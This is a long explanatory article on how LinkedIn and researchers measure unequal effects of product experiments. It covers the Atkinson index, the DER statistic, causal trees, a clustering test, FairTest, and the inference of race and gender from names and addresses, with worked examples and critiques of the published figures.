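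A higher ε gives more weight to the users with the least. At ε = 0 the index is always 0. For the two users above, it is about 0.10 at ε = 0.25 and 0.36 at ε = 0.9. From ε = 1 upwards, a single user with no sessions raises the index to its maximum of 1, so those values of ε are useless for a site with many inactive members.

LinkedIn's researchers propose finding a manager's ε with a choice experiment. The manager imagines running a company that expects a million sessions a week, 95% of them from the more active half of its users. The engineers can change the split to 70/30, but the total will fall. The manager then states the lowest total they would accept. By the formula, a minimum of 900,000 sessions gives an ε of about 0.22, and a minimum of 749,000 gives an ε of 0.5.

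According to *Fairness through Experimentation*, this person would give up 1% of sessions to avoid a 0.01 rise in the index. That figure is exact only near perfect equality. If the index starts at 0.2, they would give up 0.01/0.8 = 1.25% of sessions to avoid the same rise, and if it starts at 0.6, they would give up 2.5%. The interpretation also assumes that total sessions stay the same. If a feature raised the index from 0.20 to 0.21 but increased total sessions by 3%, this person would still want to launch it, because 1.03 × 0.79 is more than 0.80.

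### Comparing the treatment and control indices

The analyst calculates the index separately for each version of the product and subtracts:

δ = A(treatment) − A(control).

A positive δ means that the change increased inequality. The index depends only on averages of powers of the metric, so its variance can be calculated from theirs. On real LinkedIn metrics, the formula's variance estimates were typically within 4% of those from the bootstrap, a slower method that repeatedly resamples the data. The variance of δ is the sum of the index's variances under the two versions.

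The test statistic printed in the paper is δ divided by this variance, and the analyst compares that statistic with a normal distribution. The comparison is valid only if the analyst divides by the standard error, which is the square root of the variance. If δ is 0.001 and the standard error is 0.002, the correct statistic is 0.5, which is no evidence of an effect, but dividing by the variance gives 250. The error is probably a slip in the text, since the paper's theorem about a single index correctly divides by the standard deviation.

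The index also needs a metric with more than two values, because with a yes-or-no metric it only gives the same information as the average. The job site records only whether each member applied, as 1 or 0. Taking square roots leaves both numbers unchanged, so at ε = 0.5 the index is 1 minus the share who applied. The new ranking lowered the index from 0.880 to 0.876, which looks like a significant fall in inequality, even though the ranking reduced women's application rate by 0.8 points.

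The Atkinson index is more informative with counts, but it still ignores who is at the top and who is at the bottom. It would not change if the most and least active members traded places. When people within each class of users already differ a lot, the index can miss a feature that widens the gap between two classes, so *Fairness through Experimentation* is too optimistic in expecting it to catch most such features. Suppose men's and women's sessions follow the same widely spread distribution (log-normal with σ = 1), and a change raises every man's sessions by 5% and cuts every woman's by 5%. With 50,000 men and 50,000 women in each version, the difference between their lifts is 8.5 standard errors from zero. The Atkinson index rises by only 0.0005, with a standard error of 0.0018, so an analyst who looked only at the index would not detect the change.

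### Members outside the experiment

Many experiments include only some members, and a change can make those members more equal while leaving others further behind. *Fairness through Experimentation* describes a group A with little engagement, a group B with more and a group C with the most. An experiment on B and C raises engagement only in B. This reduces inequality within the experiment but probably increases it across the site, because B moves further ahead of A.

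The site-wide version of the index estimates how unequal outcomes would be across all users if everyone in the targeted segment received the change. The analyst multiplies the treatment group's totals by the ratio of segment members to treatment members, adds the totals for all members outside the segment, and calculates the index from the sums. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the control group for comparison.

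Suppose 80% of members are in group A with 1 session each, 10% in B with 4 and 10% in C with 9. The change raises B to 9. At ε = 0.5, the results are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index within the experiment (B and C) | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Index across the site | 0.20 | 0.25 |

If the three groups were the same size, however, the site-wide index would fall slightly, from 0.143 to 0.140, because the narrowing gap between B and C would reduce inequality more than the widening gap between A and B would increase it. Whether the index rises or falls depends on how many members the experiment leaves out and how far behind they are.

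### Instant job notifications

One experiment that the index flagged tested a feature called Instant Job Notifications. Within minutes of a new posting, an algorithm picked active job seekers whom the job seemed to suit and notified them on their phones and in the app. LinkedIn published these results:

| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| Interactions with jobs | +8.96% |
| Engagement, weakly connected members | +6.72% |
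| Engagement, strongly connected members | +2.66% |
| Inequality in engagement | Decreased |

All four p-values round to zero. LinkedIn scored how connected each member was by the share of pairs among the member's contacts who are not connected to each other. Five contacts make ten pairs, so if four pairs are connected, the score is 0.6. Members in the bottom 20% of scores counted as weakly connected and those in the top 20% as strongly connected. A member with many contacts could therefore count as weakly connected, such as someone with 500 colleagues who all know each other. The score follows earlier research in which people with more varied networks were more likely to change jobs.

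LinkedIn multiplied the real percentages by a random number to keep them confidential. The number came from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives values below 0.004 one time in twenty and above 3.8 equally often. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of the effects from the published figures. If LinkedIn used the same random number for every row, as its wording suggests, the ratio is still correct and weakly connected members gained about 2.5 times as much in relative terms.

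Weakly connected members may still have gained less in absolute terms. If they started with 2 sessions and strongly connected members with 8, the published lifts would add 0.13 sessions for the first group and 0.21 for the second. The Atkinson index would not rise with this wider gap, because it measures relative inequality and stays the same when everyone's value rises by the same percentage.

LinkedIn's researchers offer two explanations for the result. People with weaker networks are less likely to hear about a job from someone they know, so a notification is more likely to be news to them. Some people, including women, may also hold back from applying when a job already has many applicants, and the notification reached them before many others had applied. Both explanations are plausible, but the published table doesn't include a test of either. WiDS Worldwide describes a button with the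 opposite effect. It lets applicants ask someone they know at a company for a referral, which helps people with large networks more.

### Changes that were neutral only on average

After more than a year and thousands of experiments, the researchers reported that changes with no average effect often still affected inequality. One team promoted a feature on the site and found no harm to other features on average, but inequality in engagement had risen, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the promotion. *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* (Kahn, 2020) reports that LinkedIn ran inequality checks even on new background colours and on whether members reset their passwords by text message or email.

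Improvements to speed and reliability tended to help the least active members most, perhaps because more of them had slow phones or connections. Notifications also tended to help these members most. In one test, LinkedIn sent one or two notifications in the first week to new members who would previously have received none, which raised average engagement and reduced inequality. LinkedIn didn't publish how many neutral-looking changes had unequal effects, or how large those effects were.

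The index alone doesn't explain why inequality changed, so LinkedIn added a monthly review:

1. The system analyses every experiment from the past month.
2. A core team selects those with the largest effects on inequality, in either direction.
3. The team asks the people behind each experiment what they changed and why.
4. In a meeting, they discuss whether the effect was intended and what to do next.
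5. The team records the case, so that LinkedIn can learn which kinds of change increase or reduce inequality.

When a change increased inequality, the team usually recommended finding out which groups of members it had affected differently, for example by country or network strength. The effects were often unintended. The paper describes no correction for the number of tests, so some of the increases were probably due to chance.

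Product managers had to consider inequality but did not have to reduce it. Guillaume Saint-Jacques of LinkedIn told Kahn that the company might still launch a change that helped influencers and harmed members with weak networks, after discussing the trade-off and looking for ways to soften it. He also said that LinkedIn had no data on many protected characteristics, such as ethnicity and religion, so it tracked its least engaged members, who he said often come from underprivileged backgrounds. Tracking them would not reveal the harm from a change that helped inactive members in general but hurt active members of an ethnic minority.

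### The representation statistic

When a platform does know the groups, it can measure the distance between them directly. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* defines the DER statistic for k groups with average outcomes μ₁ to μₖ as

D = k/(k − 1) × Σ (μᵢ/(μ₁ + … + μₖ) − 1/k)².

Each group's average is divided by the sum of the averages to give a share, which the formula compares with an equal share. If two groups have shares of 60% and 40%,

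D = 2 × [(0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.4 − 0.5)²] = 0.04.

The statistic is 0 when all groups have the same average and 1 when one group has everything. It uses averages instead of totals, so a group doesn't need to be large to reach parity. If women were 80% of members, parity would mean they got 80% of the jobs. The statistic summarizes inequality across any number of groups in a single value, and nobody has to decide beforehand which group is disadvantaged.

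An experiment's effect is D in treatment minus D in control, and a fall means that the groups moved closer to parity. This can happen even when the leading group gains more. Suppose that for every 100 members, the leading group views 60 jobs a day and the other group 40. A change adds 20 views for the leaders and 16 for the others:

| | Leading group | Other group | Difference | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
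| Before | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.040 |
| After | 80 | 56 | 24 | 0.031 |

The leaders gained more views, but the others had the larger lift, 40% against 33%. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

D = ((μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂))²,

which depends only on the ratio of the two averages. DER is therefore a relative measure, like the Atkinson index. Squaring also removes the direction. If a change turned a 60/40 split into 40/60, D would stay at 0.04 although the groups had traded places.

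### The variance at parity

For two groups that make up shares p₁ and p₂ of a sample of n users, with outcome variances σ₁² and σ₂², the estimated D has approximately the variance

(1/n) × 16(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(μ₁ + μ₂)⁶ × (μ₂²σ₁²/p₁ + μ₁²σ₂²/p₂).

When μ₁ = μ₂, this incorrectly gives an error of zero, even though the averages are still noisy. The formula assumes that D changes linearly with small errors, but a square is flat at its minimum, so the approximation fails there.

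*Representation-Aware Experimentation* notes that exact equality is unusual in practice. But groups often start close to parity, and a new gap would then create inequality where there was little before. The problem makes the test too cautious in these cases. If both versions are at parity, the test statistic varies only half as much as it should, and a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% gives a false alarm in only about one in 11,000 experiments.

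D has less statistical power than the ordinary interaction test. Men and women on the job site started at the same application rate, and the new ranking raises D from 0 to 0.0067. That is 4.7 standard errors from zero, compared with 6.7 for the interaction test. The unsquared ratio, (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), gives 6.6 and also shows which group is ahead. LinkedIn applies a Bonferroni correction across all its comparisons. With D, the job site's result would still trigger an alert among nearly 20,000 comparisons, but a smaller gap might not.

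The variance formula is also less reliable in small tests. In LinkedIn experiments with about 40,000 members, its estimates differed from resampling estimates by a factor of up to 2.5, but the two agreed more closely as the samples grew.

### A simulation with 0% and 80.9% false discoveries

LinkedIn's researchers tested the alerts on artificial data made to resemble the company's metrics, in which many users have a value of zero and a few have very high ones. Each run contained 1,000 A/B tests, and 5% of these had a true interaction between the change and the user's group. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times and compared DER with a test of the difference between the two groups' effects, using a Bonferroni correction for both:

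| | DER | Difference in group lifts |
|---|---|---|
| False discoveries | 0% | 80.9% |
| Power to detect any interaction | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Power to detect interactions of at least 1% of the control average | 85% | 82.5% |
| Power to detect the largest 2.5% of DER values | 96% | 100% |

The paper concludes that the difference test is essentially unusable. However, an ordinary interaction test with a Bonferroni correction should produce almost no false discoveries, so a rate of 80.9% needs an explanation. The paper points to earlier research on data that vary over time, where such tests tend to reject the null hypothesis too often. But the simulated users are independent, and the simulation has no time dimension.

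The scale of measurement is a more likely explanation. The simulation adds its effects to the logarithm of the outcome, so they multiply the outcome itself. Suppose group 1 averages 10 sessions and group 2 averages 5, and a change raises both by 10%. The simulation treats this as no interaction, and D stays at 0.11. But in absolute terms, group 1 gained 1 session and group 2 gained 0.5. A test of absolute effects that detects this difference is correct, but the simulation records it as a false discovery.

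The table's heading refers to lifts, which would be equal here, but the text refers to a "difference-in-differences analysis", which usually compares absolute effects. If the researchers did compare absolute effects, much of the 80.9% comes from using a relative standard to judge a test of absolute differences. If they compared lifts, the standard errors must have been badly wrong. The data-generating function in the paper's appendix can't be used to determine which they compared, because a mismatched label prevents it from ever applying a treatment effect.

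In either case, the simulation is not a good reason to avoid interaction tests. Unless two groups trade places, D changes only if their lifts differ. A correctly calculated test of lifts therefore detects almost the same thing as DER, and it also shows the direction of the difference. DER's practical advantages are that it handles many groups at once and avoids slow resampling.

### The 2021 holdout

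In 2021 LinkedIn began an effort to increase what it called member value, which it measured by sessions. The effort included more than 100 experiments over several months, many meant to encourage people to post or expand their networks. To measure the combined effect, LinkedIn withheld all the changes from 2% of members. Every Member, the company's monitoring platform, flagged a significant effect on gender representation in this holdout test.

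The alert covered October 22 to November 7, 2021. Members who received the changes viewed significantly more jobs and pages than the holdout, but the gap between men and women had widened. LinkedIn's researchers then applied a causal tree, an algorithm that searches for groups that respond differently, to 15 characteristics including activity, country, gender and number of connections. It identified dormant members, those with little recent activity, among whom men visited more often under the new version and women less often. Among more active members, men and women had similar increases.

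An average over all women would have hidden much of this, because active women gained about as much as active men. The programme aimed to increase visits, but it reduced them in a group that already rarely visited.

In the second period, January 3 to 31, 2022, LinkedIn had fully released all the changes. The overall lifts were larger, and the effect on gender representation had faded, although the estimates were still negative. The researchers suggest that changes made between November and January had reduced the gap. The fading may also be regression to the mean, since LinkedIn examined this experiment because its October result was extreme. The paper doesn't test whether the effect differed between the two periods.

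A gap between dormant men and dormant women also remained in January, but their confidence intervals now overlapped. This overlap is weak evidence that the gap had closed, because the 95% intervals of two estimates with equal standard errors overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, although the difference is already significant at 2.8.

The researchers stress that these patterns can have many causes, including differences in behaviour and existing social inequalities, and that the case doesn't directly show unfairness in LinkedIn's products. Unless the October difference was a false alarm, the random holdout shows that the changes caused it. It is still unknown why dormant women responded differently and whether visiting less was bad for them.

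### Engagement, levelling down and parity

Visiting LinkedIn less often can be good or bad for someone, depending on the reason. People who have found a job have less reason to open the site, and those who visit more often may just be getting more notifications. Both measures work with any non-negative metric, so LinkedIn could apply them to replies from employers or to hires. Sessions are easier to count, though.

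Jain and colleagues examined possible harm more directly in a later LinkedIn experiment. A model that recommends profiles had given women lower scores than their real results justified. Correcting this would show women's profiles more often, which could also bring more unwanted contact. In the A/B test, women accepted 23.4% of connection requests with the corrected model and 20.3% without it. They replied to slightly fewer messages, 30.6% against 31.3%, and reported 4.6 requests per 100,000 against 4.7. Jain and colleagues found no unintended harm. But these figures are rates, so the number of unwanted requests could still have risen if women received more requests overall.

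Another objection is that inequality can fall because the best-off lose. Returning to the two users with 1 and 9 sessions and ε = 0.5:

| Change | Sessions | Average | Atkinson index | Equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 9 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Helps the less active user | 4 and 9 | 6.5 | 0.04 | 6.25 |
| Harms the more active user | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 2.25 |
| Helps both, the more active one most | 2 and 25 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 10.3 |

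The index improves when the active user loses more than half of their sessions, and it gets worse when both users gain. The equally distributed equivalent, which is the average multiplied by 1 − A, ranks the four cases more sensibly. A platform can avoid the worst mistakes by reporting both. DER has the same weakness as the index, because D falls to zero when the leading group is cut down to the other group's level.

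Some of LinkedIn's own examples involve losses for the most active or popular members. One experiment combined notifications for highly engaged members, so that someone whose post drew 55 reactions would get a few messages instead of 55. Inequality in engagement fell because the change mainly affected the most active people, who may well have welcomed fewer notifications. Packt Hub describes another case, in which LinkedIn redesigned its feed model to take about 8% of feedback, such as likes, from the top 0.1% of creators and redistribute it to the bottom 98%. The number of creators who returned to post again rose by 5%. Attention in a feed is limited, so giving more to most creators meant deliberately giving less to a few popular ones.

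*Representation-Aware Experimentation* states that equal averages are not the same as fairness or freedom from bias, since groups may want different things. If women on the job site already had better jobs than men and were looking for new ones less often, equal application rates would not be a sensible goal. Equal rates can also hide unfair treatment. For example, a ranking could show women lower-paid vacancies, and they could still apply as often as men. The paper treats a change in DER as a reason to look more closely at an experiment. At the time, LinkedIn's alerts covered only men and women, because the company lacked data on other gender identities.

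### Whether LinkedIn still uses these measures

Public sources don't show whether either system is still running. LinkedIn described both as working systems when it published them, in 2020 and 2022. Saint-Jacques, who had worked on both, had moved to Apple by the time of the 2022 paper. In 2023 Jain and colleagues cited that paper in recommending experiments to check whether a correction for bias has harmful side effects, but they didn't say whether the alerts were still in use.

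LinkedIn's more recent statements describe other checks. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) reports that Sakshi Jain, responding to the profile switches, outlined how the company looks for bias before launching new products. Jain also mentioned internal tests of the feed in that response, which Social Media Today quoted in *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?* A later Social Media Today article mentions better auditing of the feed's models for "competitive fairness". None of these accounts mentions the Atkinson index, DER or Every Member. LinkedIn may have kept the systems without discussing them, or may have replaced them.

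## Finding the affected group and knowing who belongs to it

An inequality index can show that a change affected members unequally, but it doesn't identify the people who lost out. After its 2021 holdout, LinkedIn searched for them with a causal tree, which singled out women with dormant accounts. Such a search can pick out a group whose apparent difference is only noise, and it can use only the characteristics the platform records, which often exclude race and disability.

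### Growing a causal tree

A causal tree is an algorithm that sorts users into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. The economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens introduced it in 2016. In outline, it works like this:

1. Randomly divide the users in the test into a building half and an estimation half, with both versions represented in each.
2. In the building half, try every two-way split on every recorded characteristic. Score each split as p(1 − p)d², where p is the share of users on one side and d is the difference between the two sides' treatment effects. (The published method also subtracts a penalty for noisy estimates.)
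3. Make the split with the highest score, then repeat the search within each new group until the groups would become too small.
4. Prune the tree by removing splits that predict effects poorly when the algorithm sets aside parts of the building half as a check.
5. Estimate the effect in each remaining group again, using only the estimation half.

Suppose the job site records four things about each member, including whether they look for jobs only near home. The building half gives these scores:

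| Possible split | Effects on the two sides (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Local search (45%) or wider search (55%) | −2.0 and +2.4 | 4.8 |
| Women (40%) or men (60%) | −0.9 and +1.3 | 1.2 |
| Joined in the past month (5%) or earlier (95%) | −2.2 and +0.6 | 0.4 |
| Phone (50%) or computer (50%) | +0.3 and +0.5 | 0.01 |

The tree splits on search area. Among local searchers, the best remaining split separates the newest members, and pruning happens to leave it in place. The estimation half then gives a second set of effects:

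| Group | Members per version in each half | Effect, building half | Effect, estimation half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider search | 27,500 | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Local search, joined earlier | 21,000 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Local search, joined in the past month | 1,500 | −5.2 | −1.2 |

In the estimation half, the difference between local and wider searchers is still almost nine standard errors from zero. The newest members' loss shrinks from 5.2 points to 1.2, with a standard error of 1.2, so there is no evidence that they fared worse than other local searchers.

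Gender does not appear in this tree, because the ranking has the same effect on men and women who search the same area. But three-quarters of the women search locally, compared with a quarter of the men. The average effect on women is therefore 0.75 × (−1.8) + 0.25 × 2.2 = −0.8 points, the loss that the site had already measured. An analyst who only checked whether the tree had split on gender would miss this, so the site should also count the men and women in each group. The tree also suggests a remedy, which is to stop showing distant vacancies to people who search near home.

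### Why the search often finds no group

The algorithm picks the largest differences it can find in the building half, so chance has usually exaggerated them. Measuring them again in the estimation half protects against this problem, known as the winner's curse.

Reserving half the data lowers the test's statistical power. A difference that would have an 80% chance of reaching significance in the full data has only a 51% chance in half of it, even if the tree chooses the right split. Most tests are barely large enough to detect the overall effect. An analyst who follows the procedure properly will therefore often have to report that no group was found, which does not mean that the change affected everyone equally.

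Trees are also unstable, because replacing a few users in the half of the data used to build the tree can change the first split and everything below it. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) addresses this by training a flexible model to predict each person's treatment effect, then growing a simple tree on those predictions. It also provides ways to check whether the same groups reappear when the data change slightly.

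### Race with gender, and other combinations

A change can harm a combination of groups without harming either group as a whole. Suppose 40% of members are white women, 40% white men, 10% Black women and 10% Black men:

| Effect (points) | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White members | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Black members | −2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| All members | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separate tests by gender and by race would both miss the harm, and a causal tree could too. It makes one split at a time, and neither gender nor race alone looks worth splitting on at the start.

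One solution is to test every combination of characteristics, but each added characteristic multiplies the number of cells. The next table assumes that the job site's 100,000 members per version are divided equally among the cells. The last column gives the smallest effect that a test of one cell would detect with 80% power, given a baseline application rate of 12% and no correction for the number of tests.

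| Characteristics | Cells | Members per cell in each version | Smallest detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50,000 | 0.6 |
| Gender and race (6 categories) | 12 | 8,333 | 1.4 |
| Gender, race and age (5 bands) | 60 | 1,667 | 3.2 |
| Gender, race, age and US state | 3,000 | 33 | about 22 |

In the last row, a ranking that stopped everyone in a cell from applying would probably go unnoticed. Real cells also differ in size, and the smallest ones often contain minorities. A team can keep the numbers manageable by choosing a few combinations in advance, such as Black women, and making sure the test includes enough people from each.

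### LinkedIn's clustering test

Another approach starts with many small groups and merges those that respond alike. Sepehri and DiCiccio (2020), in *Interpretable Assessment of Fairness During Model Evaluation*, describe such a test, developed at LinkedIn. The analyst chooses K groups that don't overlap, such as countries or the four cells of race and gender above, and calculates the lift and standard error for each. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

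1. Test every pair of groups for a difference in lift.
2. If every p-value is below 0.05/K², stop and report the groups as different.
3. Otherwise, merge the pair with the largest p-value, average their lifts with more weight on the more precise one, and return to the first step.

For example, four countries might have lifts of 5.0%, 4.6%, 0.4% and −0.2%, each with a standard error of 0.8. The significance threshold is 0.05/16, or about 0.003. The algorithm merges the first two countries, then the last two, which leaves clusters at 4.8% and 0.1%. These are 5.9 standard errors apart, so the algorithm stops and reports two clusters. If all four countries had merged into one cluster, it would have reported no difference. The threshold is strict because the algorithm uses the same data to form the clusters and to test them.

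This approach suits characteristics with many categories, which are hard for a tree to split because even 21 countries can be divided into two sets in over a million ways. In a simulation with opposite effects in Asia and Africa, the clustering test almost always recovered the exact list of Asian countries once the effects were moderately large. A causal tree on its default settings failed to do so even when the effects were five times larger. The tree took 95 seconds and the clustering test 27 milliseconds. However, causal trees are designed mainly to predict effects, and when the effects were small, the tree predicted them more accurately than the clustering test did.

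Sepehri and DiCiccio also ran the test on 2,218 sets of results from LinkedIn A/A tests, where no group truly differs. With 21 groups, false alarms were slightly more common than intended at strict thresholds and rarer than intended at looser ones. A different clustering method, used in Microsoft's experimentation system, wrongly found groups in seven of the 2,218 sets.

The merging rule can hide harm to a small group, because noisy estimates produce large p-values. Suppose a small country has a lift of −10% with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and a large cluster has a lift of zero with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The p-value is about 0.10, so the algorithm merges them, and the country barely changes the cluster's average. Reports of the final clusters should therefore include each group's original estimate.

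### FairTest and the Staples prices

FairTest (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015), a tool for software developers, also grows a tree, but it looks for baseline gaps instead of treatment effects. The developer names a protected attribute, such as income or race, and an output, such as price. The tool then splits users by other characteristics to find the groups in which the attribute and the output are most strongly associated. It checks these groups on data it did not use for the search and corrects for the number of tests.

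The demonstration imitates a pricing scheme at the office retailer Staples, which often gave discounts to online customers who lived within about 20 miles of a competitor's store. Tramèr and colleagues applied a similar rule to simulated customers based on US census data:

| Customers | Paid the high price, income under $50,000 | Paid the high price, income $50,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All (494,436) | 6% | 6% |
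| White Californians (23,532) | 8% | 4% |
| Black men in New York State (2,198) | 4% | 1% |

The national gap is statistically significant, with a p-value below one in a billion, but it is only half a percentage point. FairTest therefore ranks its findings by the strength of the association.

A developer can also name explanatory attributes, such as qualifications in a hiring system, and FairTest will look for associations that remain after controlling for them. This choice can hide a disparity. If the developer named distance from a competitor as an explanatory attribute, FairTest would no longer report the Staples disparity, although poorer customers would still pay more.

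An analyst could use FairTest on an A/B test by running it on the control group to find existing gaps between subgroups, then measuring how the change affects those subgroups. FairTest requires each user's protected attributes.

### Where data on race and gender come from

The most direct way to learn someone's race is to ask. LinkedIn invites its US members to report theirs in a survey, but only about 6% have done so (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*). Those who answer are not a random sample, so even if they answered before the test began and the comparison between treatment and control is fair, it measures the effect only on people willing to answer. An analysis limited to 6% of members also has standard errors about four times as large as one covering all of them. LinkedIn considered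 reweighting the survey to resemble its whole membership, but did not trust the results enough to base decisions on them.

Companies that can't ask everyone often infer race from names and addresses. The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), developed by the RAND Corporation. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

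P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)],

where the sum covers all racial categories r′. The figures come from the census. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a postal area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is 0.4 × 3/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%.

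The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Badrinarayanan and colleagues point out that this is false for Asian Americans named Kim, who are more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. They also cite evidence that BISG is less accurate for younger people.

Inferring race from names and addresses also tends to produce an unrepresentative sample. If an analyst labels people as Black only when the estimated probability exceeds 90%, the Black members in the sample will mostly have distinctive surnames or live in mostly Black areas. The change being tested may affect them differently from other Black members. Names and addresses are little help in identifying disabled users, so platforms mostly depend on what users choose to report.

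A third way to learn which group users belong to is to link them to other records. A few US states include race in their public voter files, but these files cover only registered voters. Inferring a characteristic does not necessarily avoid the legal restrictions on collecting it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) note in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* that under European data protection law, inferred characteristics may count as personal data that require consent.

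### Matching records without revealing anyone's race

LinkedIn's system combines the survey with BISG and encrypts the data, so that no team sees an identifiable member's race estimate next to that member's results. One team holds the race probabilities and a product team holds the outcomes:

1. The race team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers and lowers very high probabilities, so no record assigns a race with certainty.
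2. Each team encrypts its member identifiers with its own key, and the other team encrypts them again. The order of encryption makes no difference, so matching records end up with the same code.
3. The product team encrypts its outcomes in a way that still allows addition. The race team weights them by the race probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals for each racial group.

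Members can opt out, which creates another selection problem if people in some groups opt out more often. The random errors deliberately added to the records of who belongs to which group matter most for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of survey respondents, about 17% of the people recorded as belonging to it after the errors are added will belong to another group.

The system weights each member by their probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning them to one. A member with a 70% probability of being Black has a weight of 0.7 in the average for Black members and a total of 0.3 across the other groups' averages. Comparing these averages between treatment and control would give an estimated effect for each group, but every average would still include some people from other groups.

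Meta uses BISG in its advertising system too. According to *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the system collects the surnames and postal codes of a batch of people who saw an ad, estimates the racial mix of the whole batch, and then clears it.

### How wrong labels shrink a difference

Suppose the job site infers gender from first names. A share a of the members it labels as men really are men, and a share b of those it labels as women really are women. If mislabelled members respond to the change like others of their true gender, then

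effect on labelled men = a × (effect on men) + (1 − a) × (effect on women),

effect on labelled women = b × (effect on women) + (1 − b) × (effect on men).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed interaction = true interaction × (a + b − 1).

If 90% of the people labelled as men are men and 80% of the people labelled as women are women, the measured difference between the groups is 70% of the true difference. The job site's interaction shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.4, and detecting it takes about twice as many members. Women's apparent loss halves, from 0.8 points to 0.4, because a fifth of the people labelled as women are men, who gained from the new ranking.

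The shares a and b measure how many of the people given each label belong to that group, not how many of each group's members are labeled correctly. These shares can differ greatly when one group is small. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of users, and a method correctly labels 90% of its members and 90% of everyone else. For every 100 users, the method labels 9 minority members correctly and mislabels 9 majority members as minority. Then a is only 50% and b is about 99%, so the test measures only about half of the true difference.

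An analyst who knows a and b can divide the observed interaction by a + b − 1 to recover its true size. This also divides the standard error by the same number, so the correction doesn't make a difference easier to detect.

All this assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the effect of the change. The assumption fails if, for example, a change harms people in one neighbourhood and the labels are also based on neighbourhood. Suppose that of every 100 members, 16 are Black, and 10 live in one neighbourhood, 8 of them Black and 2 white. The site labels everyone in that neighbourhood as Black and everyone else as white. A new ranking then lowers the application rate by 2 percentage points in that neighbourhood and nowhere else.

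The true effect is −1.0 points for Black members and about −0.05 for white members, an interaction of 0.95. But the test shows a loss of 2 points among members labelled Black and no loss among those labelled white, so the estimated interaction is about twice the true one. Applying the correction formula (a = 80%, b = 91%) would raise the estimate to 2.8, almost three times the true value. If the ranking instead harmed only the Black members who live outside the district, the test would show no effect on members labelled Black and a small loss among those labelled white, so the estimated interaction would have the wrong sign.

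### Audits with inferred race

Imana and colleagues studied how errors in inferred race labels affect audits of how platforms deliver ads. In such an audit, researchers show two ads to the same audience at the same time and compare the racial mix of the people each ad reaches. These errors always make the difference between the ads look smaller if the platform's algorithm responds to people's true race, and they don't create a difference if the algorithm favours neither race.

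The errors can be large. Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 voters in North Carolina, whose records include their race, and assigned people a racial label when its probability exceeded 50%. About 47% of those labelled Black were white, and 14% of those labelled white were Black. Errors of this size would leave only about a third of a true difference, according to the dilution formula. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black to 38%, but left fewer people to study.

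They then simulated ads that reached Black users less often than normal and white users correspondingly more often. With an audience of 10,000, about 650 of whom saw each ad, the audit could detect the skew using true race, but with inferred race it missed skews of between about 8% and 26% in each direction. Larger audiences narrowed this range.

Imana and colleagues propose a correction that detected the missed skews in these simulations. However, they calculate the standard error by putting the corrected counts into the ordinary formula, which does not account for the random noise that the correction magnifies. They simulated only expected error rates and left variation in those rates to future work, so auditors should check how often the method gives false alarms before relying on it.

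In practice, errors in assigning people to groups can make differences between the groups look larger as well as smaller. Imana and colleagues cite research on Uber users by Aaron Rieke and colleagues (2022), in which using inferred race led to overestimates of some disparities and underestimates of others. Inferred race was still useful for finding the direction of a disparity.

### Who appears first in LinkedIn Talent Search

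Behzad and colleagues had to infer gender and race for about 26,000 candidates in their audit of LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. For gender, they matched first names to US Social Security records and used commercial services for names not listed there. These labels agreed with the researchers' judgement in 95% of 5,700 profiles they checked by hand. For race, they used software that relies on first and last names. Its four categories matched human judgement only 65.5% of the time, so the researchers merged the categories into "white" and "other", which raised agreement to 72%.

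The researchers found women under-represented among the first 25 candidates in nearly all the searches for specific jobs. The gap mostly disappeared by about the hundredth candidate, but recruiters start at the top and may never get that far. When the researchers repeated searches over five days, women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25, but outsiders can't tell whether someone who disappears from the list has been hired.

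Behzad and colleagues measured under-representation by dividing each gender's share of the top results by its share of all candidates found, taking the logarithm, and reporting the lower of the two values. LinkedIn said in 2019 that reordering candidates had brought the average for the top 100 to −0.011, which means the worse-off gender had about 99% of its expected share. The audit estimated −0.213, or about 81%.

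This comparison suggests that the results are less balanced than LinkedIn reported, but it doesn't necessarily show that the ranking disfavours women. Even a random order gives a negative average, because one gender usually falls short by chance and the measure always uses that gender's score. Women's own average in the top 25 was −0.253 in general searches by occupation and −0.144 in searches for specific jobs, compared with −0.105 when the researchers shuffled the candidates. The evidence that the ranking disfavours women is fairly strong for general searches and much weaker for specific ones.

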